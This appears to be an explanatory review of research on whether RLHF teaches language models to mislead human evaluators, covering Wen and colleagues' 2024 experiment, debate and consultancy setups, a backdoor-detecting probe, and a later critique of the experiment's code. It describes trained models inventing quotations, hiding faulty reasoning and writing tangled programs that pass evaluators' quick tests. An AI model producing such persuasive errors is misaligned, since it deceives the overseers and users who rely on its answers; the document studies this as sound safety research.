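# Evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to mislead evaluators

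## How training on approval can reward convincing errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it to help turn a system that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The people rating the answers cannot always tell whether they are right. When they can't, training rewards whatever convinced them, so a persuasive wrong answer can be rewarded as much as a correct one.

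To test whether this teaches models to mislead their evaluators, some researchers train a model on approval and then measure whether people accept more of its mistakes. Misleading here means causing a false belief, whether or not the model intends it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that evaluators with a few minutes per answer approved more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. Other researchers leave out the training and have an adviser argue for a right or a wrong answer in front of a judge.

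### From ratings to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model on questions paired with good answers, so that it responds to requests. Next, people choose the better of alternative answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and to give any answer a single score. In the last step, the language model, called the policy, writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

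The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn raters' choices into scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In this model, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and if one score is a point higher, the rater picks that answer about 73% of the time. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so truth affects the scores only as far as it influenced the raters. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often not correct, since it only had to beat the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may have been wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that some raters make up a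 preference on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

A reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones it learned from. In the last step, an unconstrained optimiser soon finds strange text that scores well for no good reason. Lambert's examples include repeated phrases, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that leads to a badly wrong answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the new policy's outputs, the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Most RLHF implementations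 still used this penalty in 2026.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward answers that pass an automatic check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that training still relies on expert labels and ratings by other language models in areas that are harder to check, such as creative writing or the design of experiments. (Training with a language model as the judge is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.) So approval probably influences training most in the areas where raters are most likely to be wrong.

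### Correctness, approval and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are often conflated in discussions of RLHF. Correctness (R*) is what developers want. Establishing it takes experts without a time limit or, for a computer program, a thorough set of tests, which is too expensive at the scale of training. Human reward (R-human) is an individual evaluator's judgment, usually made in a hurry. Training reward (R-train) is the score that the policy is optimised against, typically from a reward model.

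Human ratings diverge from correctness because people take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and favor answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model's scores diverge from human ratings because the model only imitates them, and it also reproduces the raters' weaknesses.

Reward hacking means raising the training reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. It is often obvious. Wen and colleagues cite a boat in a video game that circled endlessly to hit the same target, and a summariser, trained on an automatic score, whose summaries were barely readable. A developer who saw such output would discard it. This section concerns cases where R-train and R-human rise together but R* does not. This should be harder for a policy to achieve, because it never receives R-human during training and has to find a flaw in the reward model that people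 share. Wen and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry" for the persuasive wrong answers that result from ordinary training, with no prompt or data designed to produce them.

Detecting whether training has rewarded convincing errors takes several measurements and a known correct answer, the ground truth. Human approval is the share of outputs that evaluators call correct, whether or not they are. The evaluation error rate is the share of all judgments that disagree with the ground truth. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators call correct. Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates cover the same questions.

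Reports should give the rate of false positives, where a rater accepts a bad answer, separately from other errors. False positives teach the policy that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, as Elasky and colleagues observe.

### The formula for the trained policy

The trade-off between reward and drift has an exact solution. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r(x,y) for the reward, and β for the weight on the penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

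$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Since the probabilities must sum to one, add a Lagrange multiplier λ and set the derivative for each answer to zero. This gives r − β(log(π/π₀) + 1) + λ = 0, so log(π/π₀) equals r/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Taking exponentials,

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

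where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues present this as an established result. In words, the trained policy is the starting policy reweighted, with each answer's share multiplied by exp(reward/β).

The easiest way to see what β does is to compare two answers. Z(x) cancels, and training multiplies the odds of one against the other by exp(difference in reward/β). Suppose one answer scores 0.3 higher. With β = 1 its odds improve by a factor of 1.35; with β = 0.25 the factor is 3.3, and with β = 0.1 it is 20. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model could already produce, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. (Some papers define β the other way up, so that a larger value means more pressure.)

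*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the reward comes from people who cannot check the model's answers, the evidence is about their approval. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the mathematics is the same when the reward is a real test of correctness, and only the source of the reward differs. The same paper notes that practical algorithms only approximate this objective, so the formula describes the direction in which training pushes but doesn't reliably predict how any particular model will turn out.

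### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show why one statistic isn't enough. Before training, 20% of a model's answers are right and convincing, 30% are right and plain, 20% are wrong and convincing, and 30% are wrong and plain, so half are correct. The reward is the chance that a grader approves the answer, and β is 0.25.

A grader who cannot check whether answers are correct might approve convincing ones 70% of the time and plain ones 40% of the time. Training on this 0.3 gap in approval multiplies the odds of a convincing answer by 3.3, which raises the share of convincing answers from 40% to about 69%. Right and wrong convincing answers gain equally, so correctness stays at 50%, but approval of wrong answers rises from 52% to about 61%.

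A grader who can check answers, but imperfectly, might approve 85% of answers that are right and convincing, 75% of those that are right and plain, 60% of those that are wrong and convincing, and 30% of those that are wrong and plain. After training on these approvals, about 79% of answers are correct. But the approval rate for wrong answers rises from 42% to about 51%, because plain errors have nearly vanished, leaving mostly convincing ones.

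| Measure | Grader who cannot check: before → after | Grader who can check: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 50.0% → 50.0% | 50.0% → 79.0% |
| Human approval | 52.0% → 60.7% | 60.5% → 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 52.0% → 60.7% | 42.0% → 50.7% |
| Evaluation error rate | 50.0% → 50.0% | 31.5% → 26.5% |

The false positive rate would rise with other numbers too. Training reweights the wrong answers to any single question by the same exponential function of reward. When the reward is the chance of approval, the average chance of approval among those wrong answers must rise unless the grader scores them all alike. Better grading can make wrong answers rarer, but those that remain will be the ones the grader is most likely to approve. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result for any trait that is over-represented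 among high-reward answers.

The false positive rate rises by almost nine percentage points in both columns, but the effect on someone who relies on approved answers differs. The share of approved answers that are wrong stays at half when the grader cannot check them, and falls from about 35% to 14% when the grader can. Because the false positive rate and correctness can rise together, a study has to report both to show harm.

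The example assumes that the reward is identical to the grader's own judgment, so the rise isn't guaranteed in a real experiment. An actual reward model makes errors, and some of the tricks that earn a high reward from it wouldn't persuade a person. If human evaluators do accept more wrong answers after training, the policy has learned something that works on people as well as on the reward model.

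### Debate and consultancy as stand-ins

Much of the evidence on whether people can resist a persuasive error comes from experiments that don't involve RLHF but grew out of a proposal to improve on it. Because some tasks may be too complicated for a person to judge directly, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements while a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The term "debate" now covers any test in which two advisers argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, before a judge. Researchers hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing it.

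To find out whether a debate opponent helps the judge, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used consultancy, in which a single adviser, assigned the right or the wrong answer with equal probability, tries to convince a judge who can ask questions. The paper describes consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. In both consultancy and RLHF, a person without the relevant expertise faces one source that knows more and may not be reliable. If raters can't tell true from false, RLHF will train models to sound truthful. Consultancy skips the training and presents the judge with a dishonest adviser from the start.

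That shortcut makes the adviser a loose stand-in for a model trained with RLHF. The experimenter assigns the side, so the adviser argues for a falsehood half the time, whereas a model after RLHF may be right far more often and has no instruction to deceive. The adviser is also usually a person or a prompted model whose way of arguing has not been shaped by earlier verdicts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that their experiments test debate only with ready-made models and give no direct evidence about training. Exceptions that do train the advisers include *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

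Consultancy also differs from RLHF in that the judge and the adviser converse. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, model RLHF more literally, as one argument that a judge scores without replying. In their small test with a language model as judge, consultancy favoured truth over falsehood less than this one-way version did. They suspect that the back-and-forth gives a dishonest adviser more room to manipulate. If people behave similarly, consultancy overstates how hard it is for an RLHF rater to avoid being misled. Consultancy may be a better model of ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

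Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which side to argue and so is never forced to lie. This is closer to a trained assistant that is sometimes sincerely mistaken, insofar as a model can be sincere. Ordinary consultancy measures how well an adviser assigned to argue for a wrong answer can persuade a judge, but the training experiments are needed to show that RLHF produces such an adviser.

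### Hidden texts and the QuALITY questions

All of these studies need a judge who knows less than the adviser, and questions whose answers the researchers know. The common solution is information asymmetry, in which the adviser can read the source text and the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues let their judges see only the arguments and short verified quotations from a story. This arrangement is clean but artificial. Kenton and colleagues object that future AI systems will probably outdo people in reasoning and factual knowledge too, so a test in which the judge lacks only a document captures only part of the gap.

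The texts mostly come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on passages of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most of the passages are science-fiction stories, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Paid writers read each passage in full and earned bonuses for questions that were hard but had one clear answer. Other readers then read the whole passage without a time limit and answered the questions, and their majority vote, together with the writer's own answer, set the ground truth. A separate set of readers had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and 5 more to choose an answer. Most of these hurried readers chose wrongly on almost exactly half of the questions, which form the subset QuALITY-HARD. The majority vote of a new group without a time limit matched the ground truth on 93.5% of a sample of all questions and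 on 89.1% of the hard ones, so a small part of what later studies count as evaluators' error may be genuine disagreement about the text.

Later experiments usually kept only two of the four options, the correct answer and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting. Michael and colleagues weakened the judge by hiding the story, while Wen and colleagues left the passage in view but limited the time, so their evaluators could in principle have caught every error by reading.

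## The 2024 experiment with reading questions and programs

Before this experiment, researchers who studied misleading models had usually made the models mislead on purpose. Some prompted a model to deceive people, some trained one to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared, and others designed a reward that was easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues call these methods "intended sophistry". They point out that such work doesn't show whether models also mislead people when nobody sets them up to. So they trained models with ordinary prompts, data and rewards to see whether unintended sophistry would appear. They released the paper in September 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

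### Tasks, models and rewards

A computer can mark the answers in both tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between the two remaining options of a QuALITY question and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems, each with a reference solution and an average of 34 tests. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

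Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For reading, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 answers and arguments from the debate study by Michael and colleagues. For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on 2,148 problems with their reference solutions. Every comparison below is between these fine-tuned models and the same models after further training with proximal policy optimisation, the usual RLHF algorithm, on 8,525 reading examples or 2,165 programming problems.

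The reading task had two alternative reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgments of QuALITY answers and arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for another study of debate. Those judges had no time limit. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one. Visitors can ask about anything, so this reward model was trained on people's general preferences and then applied to an unfamiliar task.

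For programming, Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule. In a pilot study, their evaluators often checked programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. The rule gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes the two simplest of its APPS tests, and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simpler if more programs from the starting model passed it.

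This rule imitated the evaluators well. Its correlation with their ratings was 0.59, only slightly below the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of 0.49 with the ratings, so the two simplest tests predicted an evaluator's decision better than the full set did. However, the training used no human ratings. The programming experiment therefore tests what happens when training rewards people's checking habits, and it is RLHF only in a slightly loose sense.

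### The evaluators and their time limits

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and kept 35. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people and kept 10. These were college students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience, and some had also tried competitive programming.

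Every evaluator first judged ten practice examples. The researchers then dropped readers who were wrong too often, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also dropped programmers who wrote careless tests or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's answers as their own. If anything, this screening should have made the remaining evaluators harder to fool.

Evaluators on the reading task saw the question, both options, the passage and the model's answer with its argument, and had three minutes to decide. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could write tests and run the program, but the interface blocked copying so that they couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and no one saw the same question twice.

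The evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so unsure evaluators were counted as rejecting the output. A more polished argument can therefore raise approval just by moving people from "unsure" to "probably right".

Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. For programs, pay also depended on stated confidence. A correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, "unsure" paid $2, and a wrong verdict paid $2 at 75% and $1 at full confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn that the stated confidence levels aren't true probabilities. Claiming full confidence always had the highest expected pay. Someone with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 by claiming to be certain either way, $3 by claiming 75% and $2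 by answering "unsure". But the scheme paid the same for approving as for rejecting, so it can't by itself explain why approval rose after training.

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and collected verdicts on both models' outputs. On 200 of the questions, the models were either both right or both wrong, in about equal numbers. On the other 50, only one model was right. They then reweighted the verdicts so that correctness, approval and the evaluation error rate would reflect the natural mix of questions. The false positive rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it should be based on about 100 questions in each comparison.

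Three minutes is too short to read a full QuALITY passage at average speed. Pang and colleagues give an average length of 5,159 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,900 words by their own conversion. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words a minute and non-fiction at 238. At those speeds, an average passage would take 15 or 16 minutes, so an evaluator could read about a fifth of it in three. Even the shortest passages, at about 1,500 words, would take about six minutes, and the evaluator also has to read the question and the model's argument.

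So the evaluators had to skim or search for the relevant parts. How well that works depends on how much of the text a question requires. Careful readers consulted by Pang and colleagues judged that 26% of the hard questions and 22% of the easy ones required at least a third of the passage. Hardly anyone could have read that much in time. On the other questions, an evaluator who knew where to look had a fair chance of finding the evidence.

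### Approval rose and correctness barely moved

Training had the same broad effect with all three rewards.

| Setup | Change in human approval | Evaluation error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
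| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that correctness barely increased in any of the three, though a developer who tracked only approval would have seen gains of 6 to 14 points. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the code cut off most of each story before the model saw it, which may be one reason correctness barely increased on the reading questions. They did not find the same effect after fixing this and other problems.

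In the abstract, Wen and colleagues report that false positive rates increased "by 24.1%" on QuALITY and "18.3%" on APPS. These are percentage points. On QuALITY, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, a relative increase of 59%. The rise on APPS is a relative increase of 62%. The 24.1-point figure comes from the task-specific reward, and the general reward produced a rise of 23.5 points.

A higher false positive rate alone doesn't show harm, because it can also rise when a model becomes more accurate, as in the invented example in the previous section. The error rate is more informative, since it stayed level or fell in that example but rose by 7 to 16 points in this experiment. Before training, evaluators had some ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, especially for programs, but they lost much of it afterwards. This is probably because they had relied on clues that an output was wrong,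 such as a muddled argument or a program that crashed, and training removed those clues without making the outputs right.

With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers had an error rate of 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

False positives can't account for all of the change in evaluators' judgments. If about half of the model's answers were wrong, approving 24 percentage points more of them would raise overall approval by about 12 points. Approval rose by only 6, so evaluators must also have approved fewer of the right answers, which greater trust alone wouldn't explain. (The calculation is rough, because the false positive rate leaves out questions that only one of the models got wrong.) Evaluators were probably unsure about some of the right answers they rejected.

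The evaluators' stated confidence also changed. On the reading task, they rated more of the wrong answers as 100% certain to be right. On the programming task, most of the increase was in ratings of 75%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the students knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to declare a program free of bugs. Their caution was probably sincere, because it cost them money under the payment scheme.

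### Could chance or laziness explain it?

In the reading task, the same starting model had a false positive rate of 41.0% in the comparison for one reward and 46.7% in the comparison for the other. The two rates come from different sets of wrong answers, so the gap gives some idea of how much the measure varies with the choice of questions. With 100 wrong outputs per model and one verdict on each, the standard error of a before-and-after difference would be about 7 points. The observed rises are then roughly 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance in the sampling of questions.

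That calculation treats every verdict as independent, which is wrong when ten students judge hundreds of programs. A few gullible people could have produced the result, so Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models. It was higher after training for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% (nine of ten) with the programming reward. They also ran paired t-tests, which estimate how often a difference this large would arise if training had no effect. The p-values were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, in the same order. The programming result is the weakest on this test, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, mainly because there were so few evaluators.

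People did not stop trying when the outputs looked good. Readers used their full three minutes on both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety among them. But the time limits were tight. Readers ran out of time on both models, so we can't tell from their equal times whether they would have needed longer for the trained model's arguments.

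### Training on correctness instead

In the most useful control, Wen and colleagues changed the reward, training models directly on the ground truth. The reading model received a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the APPS tests. Human evaluators then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

In the control, correctness rose. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. The control shows that the training code could improve a model, so a broken optimiser doesn't explain why correctness stood still in the main experiment. The smaller increase in the false positive rate also suggests that the choice of reward caused much of the rise in persuasive errors.

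The programming task supports that conclusion better than the reading task. In the reading control, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, not on the quality of the argument. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, which counts as rejection, so the low false positive rate is unsurprising. The programming comparison is cleaner because both rewards are based on tests of the same kind of program and differ only in how many tests it has to pass. With the full set of tests, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

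This suggests that where thorough tests exist, using all of them could remedy the problem. But people turn to human approval mostly for tasks that have no such tests.

### How the wrong arguments persuaded readers

Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' written reasons to work out what had changed. Both reading models made up evidence, but the trained one did it better. One QuALITY question asks why a doctor could examine Parks, an alien living on Earth, without becoming suspicious. The right answer is that Parks's species has almost the same anatomy as humans. Both models chose the other option, that Parks's disguise was too strong.

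The starting model supported this with an invented remark by the doctor that ended in nonsense ("You're a human being at all"). The evaluator rejected it because the evidence didn't support the answer. The trained model wrote a more fluent version, in which the doctor pats Parks on the back and declares him a fine, healthy specimen of a human being, and added that even his own mother would not recognise him. The evaluator approved, and wrote that the evidence "directly states" how good the disguise was. But the quotation fits the correct answer at least as well, since a doctor would also say this to an alien whose body happened to look human.

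Sometimes the trained model quoted real passages that only appeared to support its answer. These are harder to catch than fabricated quotations, because an evaluator who looks them up will find them in the text and may be reassured.

The trained model also usually defended the same option throughout an answer, while the starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which revealed the error. The trained model was also better at hiding bad reasoning. In one answer about academic publishing, it linked its claims with "since", so that a false conclusion seemed to follow from a true premise. The evaluator called the logic reasonable and approved the answer with 75% confidence, but noted that the terms needed defining.

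### How the wrong programs passed inspection

Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one problem, the program receives a list of 1s and −1s and must decide, for various stretches of the list, whether rearranging the whole list could make that stretch add up to zero.

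The starting model put its check in a short, separate function that looked only at the two ends of the stretch, and evaluators easily found the mistake there. The trained model's program had no such function. It worked through a sorted list of queries in nested loops while keeping running totals, which made it hard to follow. Evaluators tested it instead of reading it, and accepted it when it passed every test they tried. Both programs were wrong, but the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the original APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's.

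Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that programmers usually divide their code into. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. And they contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. A simpler explanation is that the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and a program that passes easy tests will often pass other easy tests, whoever writes them. This still misleads people, but it doesn't require the model to predict how they will evaluate its code. The reward ignored readability, so the tangled code was probably a side effect of training, and it happened to push evaluators towards the kind of check the program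 could pass.

The reading model became better at arguing for wrong answers, while the programming model became better at the one narrow part of the job that people tend to check.

### A detector that worked on a backdoored model

If people miss these errors, a detector that uses the model's internal activity might find them. Earlier in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported that such a detector was very successful on a "sleeper agent", a model that several of the same researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt.

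Their detector, called a probe, is built from just two versions of a short exchange in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the model's internal activations on one version from those on the other gives a direction in activation space. The probe scores each new program by how far the model's activations on it lie along this direction. On the sleeper agent, the probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning a 99.3% chance of giving a randomly chosen bad output a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

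Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model after RLHF. To give it a better chance, they added a small neural network, searched over many settings and reported the best result. The probe still did little better than guessing, although the same approach worked on the sleeper agent. They conclude that a method that catches deliberately built deception may fail on errors that arise from ordinary training, and that researchers should test detectors on both.

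*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) treats a probe's near-chance result as a failure to transfer from one task to another, not as evidence that the model has no internal signal of its errors. A sleeper agent's flawed code follows a trigger, so a probe can succeed by detecting whatever the trigger sets off inside the model. Wen and colleagues' model had no trigger. It may have had some internal sign that a program was wrong which this probe missed, or it may not have registered the mistake, as a small model writing difficult programs often wouldn't. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it is weak evidence about whether the model "knew" that it was wrong.

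### Limitations that the researchers acknowledge

The experiment covers only two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing short algorithmic programs. Wen and colleagues expect similar results in open-ended question answering and practical software engineering, because rewards there depend on human judgments with the same weaknesses. This suggests an effect in the same direction, but not how large it would be. Evaluators also judged only whether each output was correct. They might be harder to fool if they gave more detailed feedback, such as marking which sentence is wrong.

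Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' ability either. Their readers and programmers were competent and worked under time limits of 3 to 10 minutes, which the researchers took from earlier studies and describe as decent but not generous. They note that the ratings companies collect often come from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each. The evaluators in this study were careful by comparison. The researchers also warn that developers who check a few outputs by hand could be misled in the same way, since developers are human too. But a developer can spend an afternoon on one program, and the study included no one who had that long or was much more skilled than these students. The researchers leave testing more and less capable evaluators to later work.

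## The dispute over how the 2024 experiment was built

The most serious criticism of Wen and colleagues' experiment concerns the training, while the limitations they acknowledge mostly concern the evaluators. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the code left the models trained on the reading task with little to learn except persuasion. They posted their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026.

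The critics agree that training on human feedback clearly gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they think this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. But they argue that the 2024 experiment is poor evidence of whether, or how much, the same thing happens in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

### A model that always gave the same answer

The critics originally planned to build on the published code and study the same effect with AI feedback, not to check the result. Fluri began the project in 2024, during an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The group first reran the original training on the reading task, using the general reward model. As in the paper, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

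The trained models' answers barely depended on the questions. Chandna and colleagues found that each model settled on either "A" or "B" and gave that letter about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions, which they had not known.

If the right answer is "B" about half the time, a model that always answers "B" will be right about half the time, however well it argues. It is then much like a consultant who has been assigned a side to argue. Training can improve its arguments but can hardly change its accuracy until it stops favouring one letter.

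### The policy received only the opening of each story

The critics looked for a cause in the code and found that it cut every story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average QuALITY passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at once, but the model's limit is about 8.5 times the one in the code. Chandna and colleagues add that Llama 3.1, which can process about 128,000 tokens, came out a couple of months before the paper.

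To estimate how much this mattered, they gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened one, the question and both options, and asked whether the shortened version was enough to settle the answer. GPT-4o answered that it was not enough for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. To check GPT-4o's reliability, they also had it answer each question from the full story, and it was right 95% and 92% of the time, respectively.

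These figures put a rough ceiling on the accuracy that training could achieve. If the opening settles 13.6% of the validation questions and the model has to guess on the others, its accuracy can reach about 57%, compared with about 52% before training. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because the critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text settled the answer "unambiguously", so an opening that only hinted at the answer counted as insufficient. Still, the finding that correctness barely increased means much less if there was little room for it to increase.

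A control experiment in the original paper complicates this. Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model directly for choosing the right option, and its answers became more accurate. If the control used the same shortened stories, which seems likely since its purpose was to change only the reward, the model had at least some room to improve. In the main experiment, it also lacked a reward that indicated when its answer was right.

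### The reward models received no story at all

During training, both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer with its argument, but no part of the story. Wen and colleagues had also trained the task-specific reward model without the stories, so it could not have learned how an argument relates to the text.

The reward models in this experiment had to score claims about a story from the claims alone, which is the clearest departure from ordinary RLHF. A reward model usually receives the prompt along with the answer, including any document in the prompt, so it has the information it needs to judge the answer, though it may still judge badly.

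Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that the reward model could not reward correctness at all. An argument for the right answer may sound better on average, even to someone who hasn't read the text. But most of that advantage comes from having real evidence to cite, and the policy had seen little of that evidence. A model that never received the relevant scene can't quote it, which would explain why the reading models so often invented quotations. The reward model couldn't tell invented quotations from real ones, so training favoured the more fluent inventions.

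### The rerun with full stories

The critics then tried to repair the training, again with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, so they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which could take in longer texts. The original prompt asked for the answer first and then the justification, so they had the policy write its reasoning before its answer. Finally, they rewrote the reward model's prompt to resemble the one in Khan and colleagues' debate study, which Wen and colleagues had also used as a guide.

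With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, and the policy stopped favouring one letter and divided its answers fairly evenly between "A" and "B".

In the appendix, the critics describe the same improvement as a rise from 36% to 70% over 30,000 training episodes. They don't reconcile the two pairs of figures, but they do give a likely reason for the low starting point. Early in training, the policy sometimes reached its token limit while reasoning and never gave an answer. These responses presumably counted as wrong, which would explain how accuracy on a two-option question could be so far below 50%. If the policy was right half the time when it did answer, about 28% of its responses would have lacked an answer. Some of the 34-point rise is therefore probably the policy learning to finish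 on time, and the rise from 49% to 72% is the better measure of improvement. Even that rise may include some learning of the format, but a model that was only guessing would not reach 72% by learning the format alone.

The rerun is a strong result about accuracy, but it doesn't test whether the repaired model misleads people, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain the programming model or rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward model, although they see no reason why that reward model would avoid the same problems. They blame a tight academic budget, since each run with full stories took eight A100 processors about three days.

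The critics conceded on LessWrong that their evidence was not comprehensive. In the conference version, they argue that the bugs alone are enough to threaten the original conclusions. This seems right for the reading task, even without further runs. The programming task needs a separate argument.

### Taking the stories away again

The rerun changed several things at once, so the critics carried out an ablation, a test that undoes one change to find out what it contributed. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but again cut the stories short for the policy and withheld them from the reward model. (The critique numbers the changes inconsistently, and a commenter on LessWrong asked which ones this run had kept. The surrounding text makes it clear that only the access to full stories was undone.)

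Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from the full stories. However, the critics report that this run didn't show reward hacking either. They define reward hacking here as training reward rising while correctness falls, and correctness didn't fall.

| Model and prompts | Short story for the policy, none for the reward model | Full story for both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, original prompts | Accuracy about 52% → 50%, reward rose | Not run |
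| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy near 50%, reward apparently rose | Accuracy 49% → 72%, reward rose |

This result is hard to reconcile with another of the critics' claims, that the reward hacking in their simulations was "entirely due to issues 1 and 2", meaning the missing stories. The stories were also missing in the ablation, but the hacking, as they define it, did not come back. So the missing stories can't have been sufficient to cause it. Testing whether they were necessary would require filling the empty cell in the table, but Llama 2 can't take in a passage of average length.

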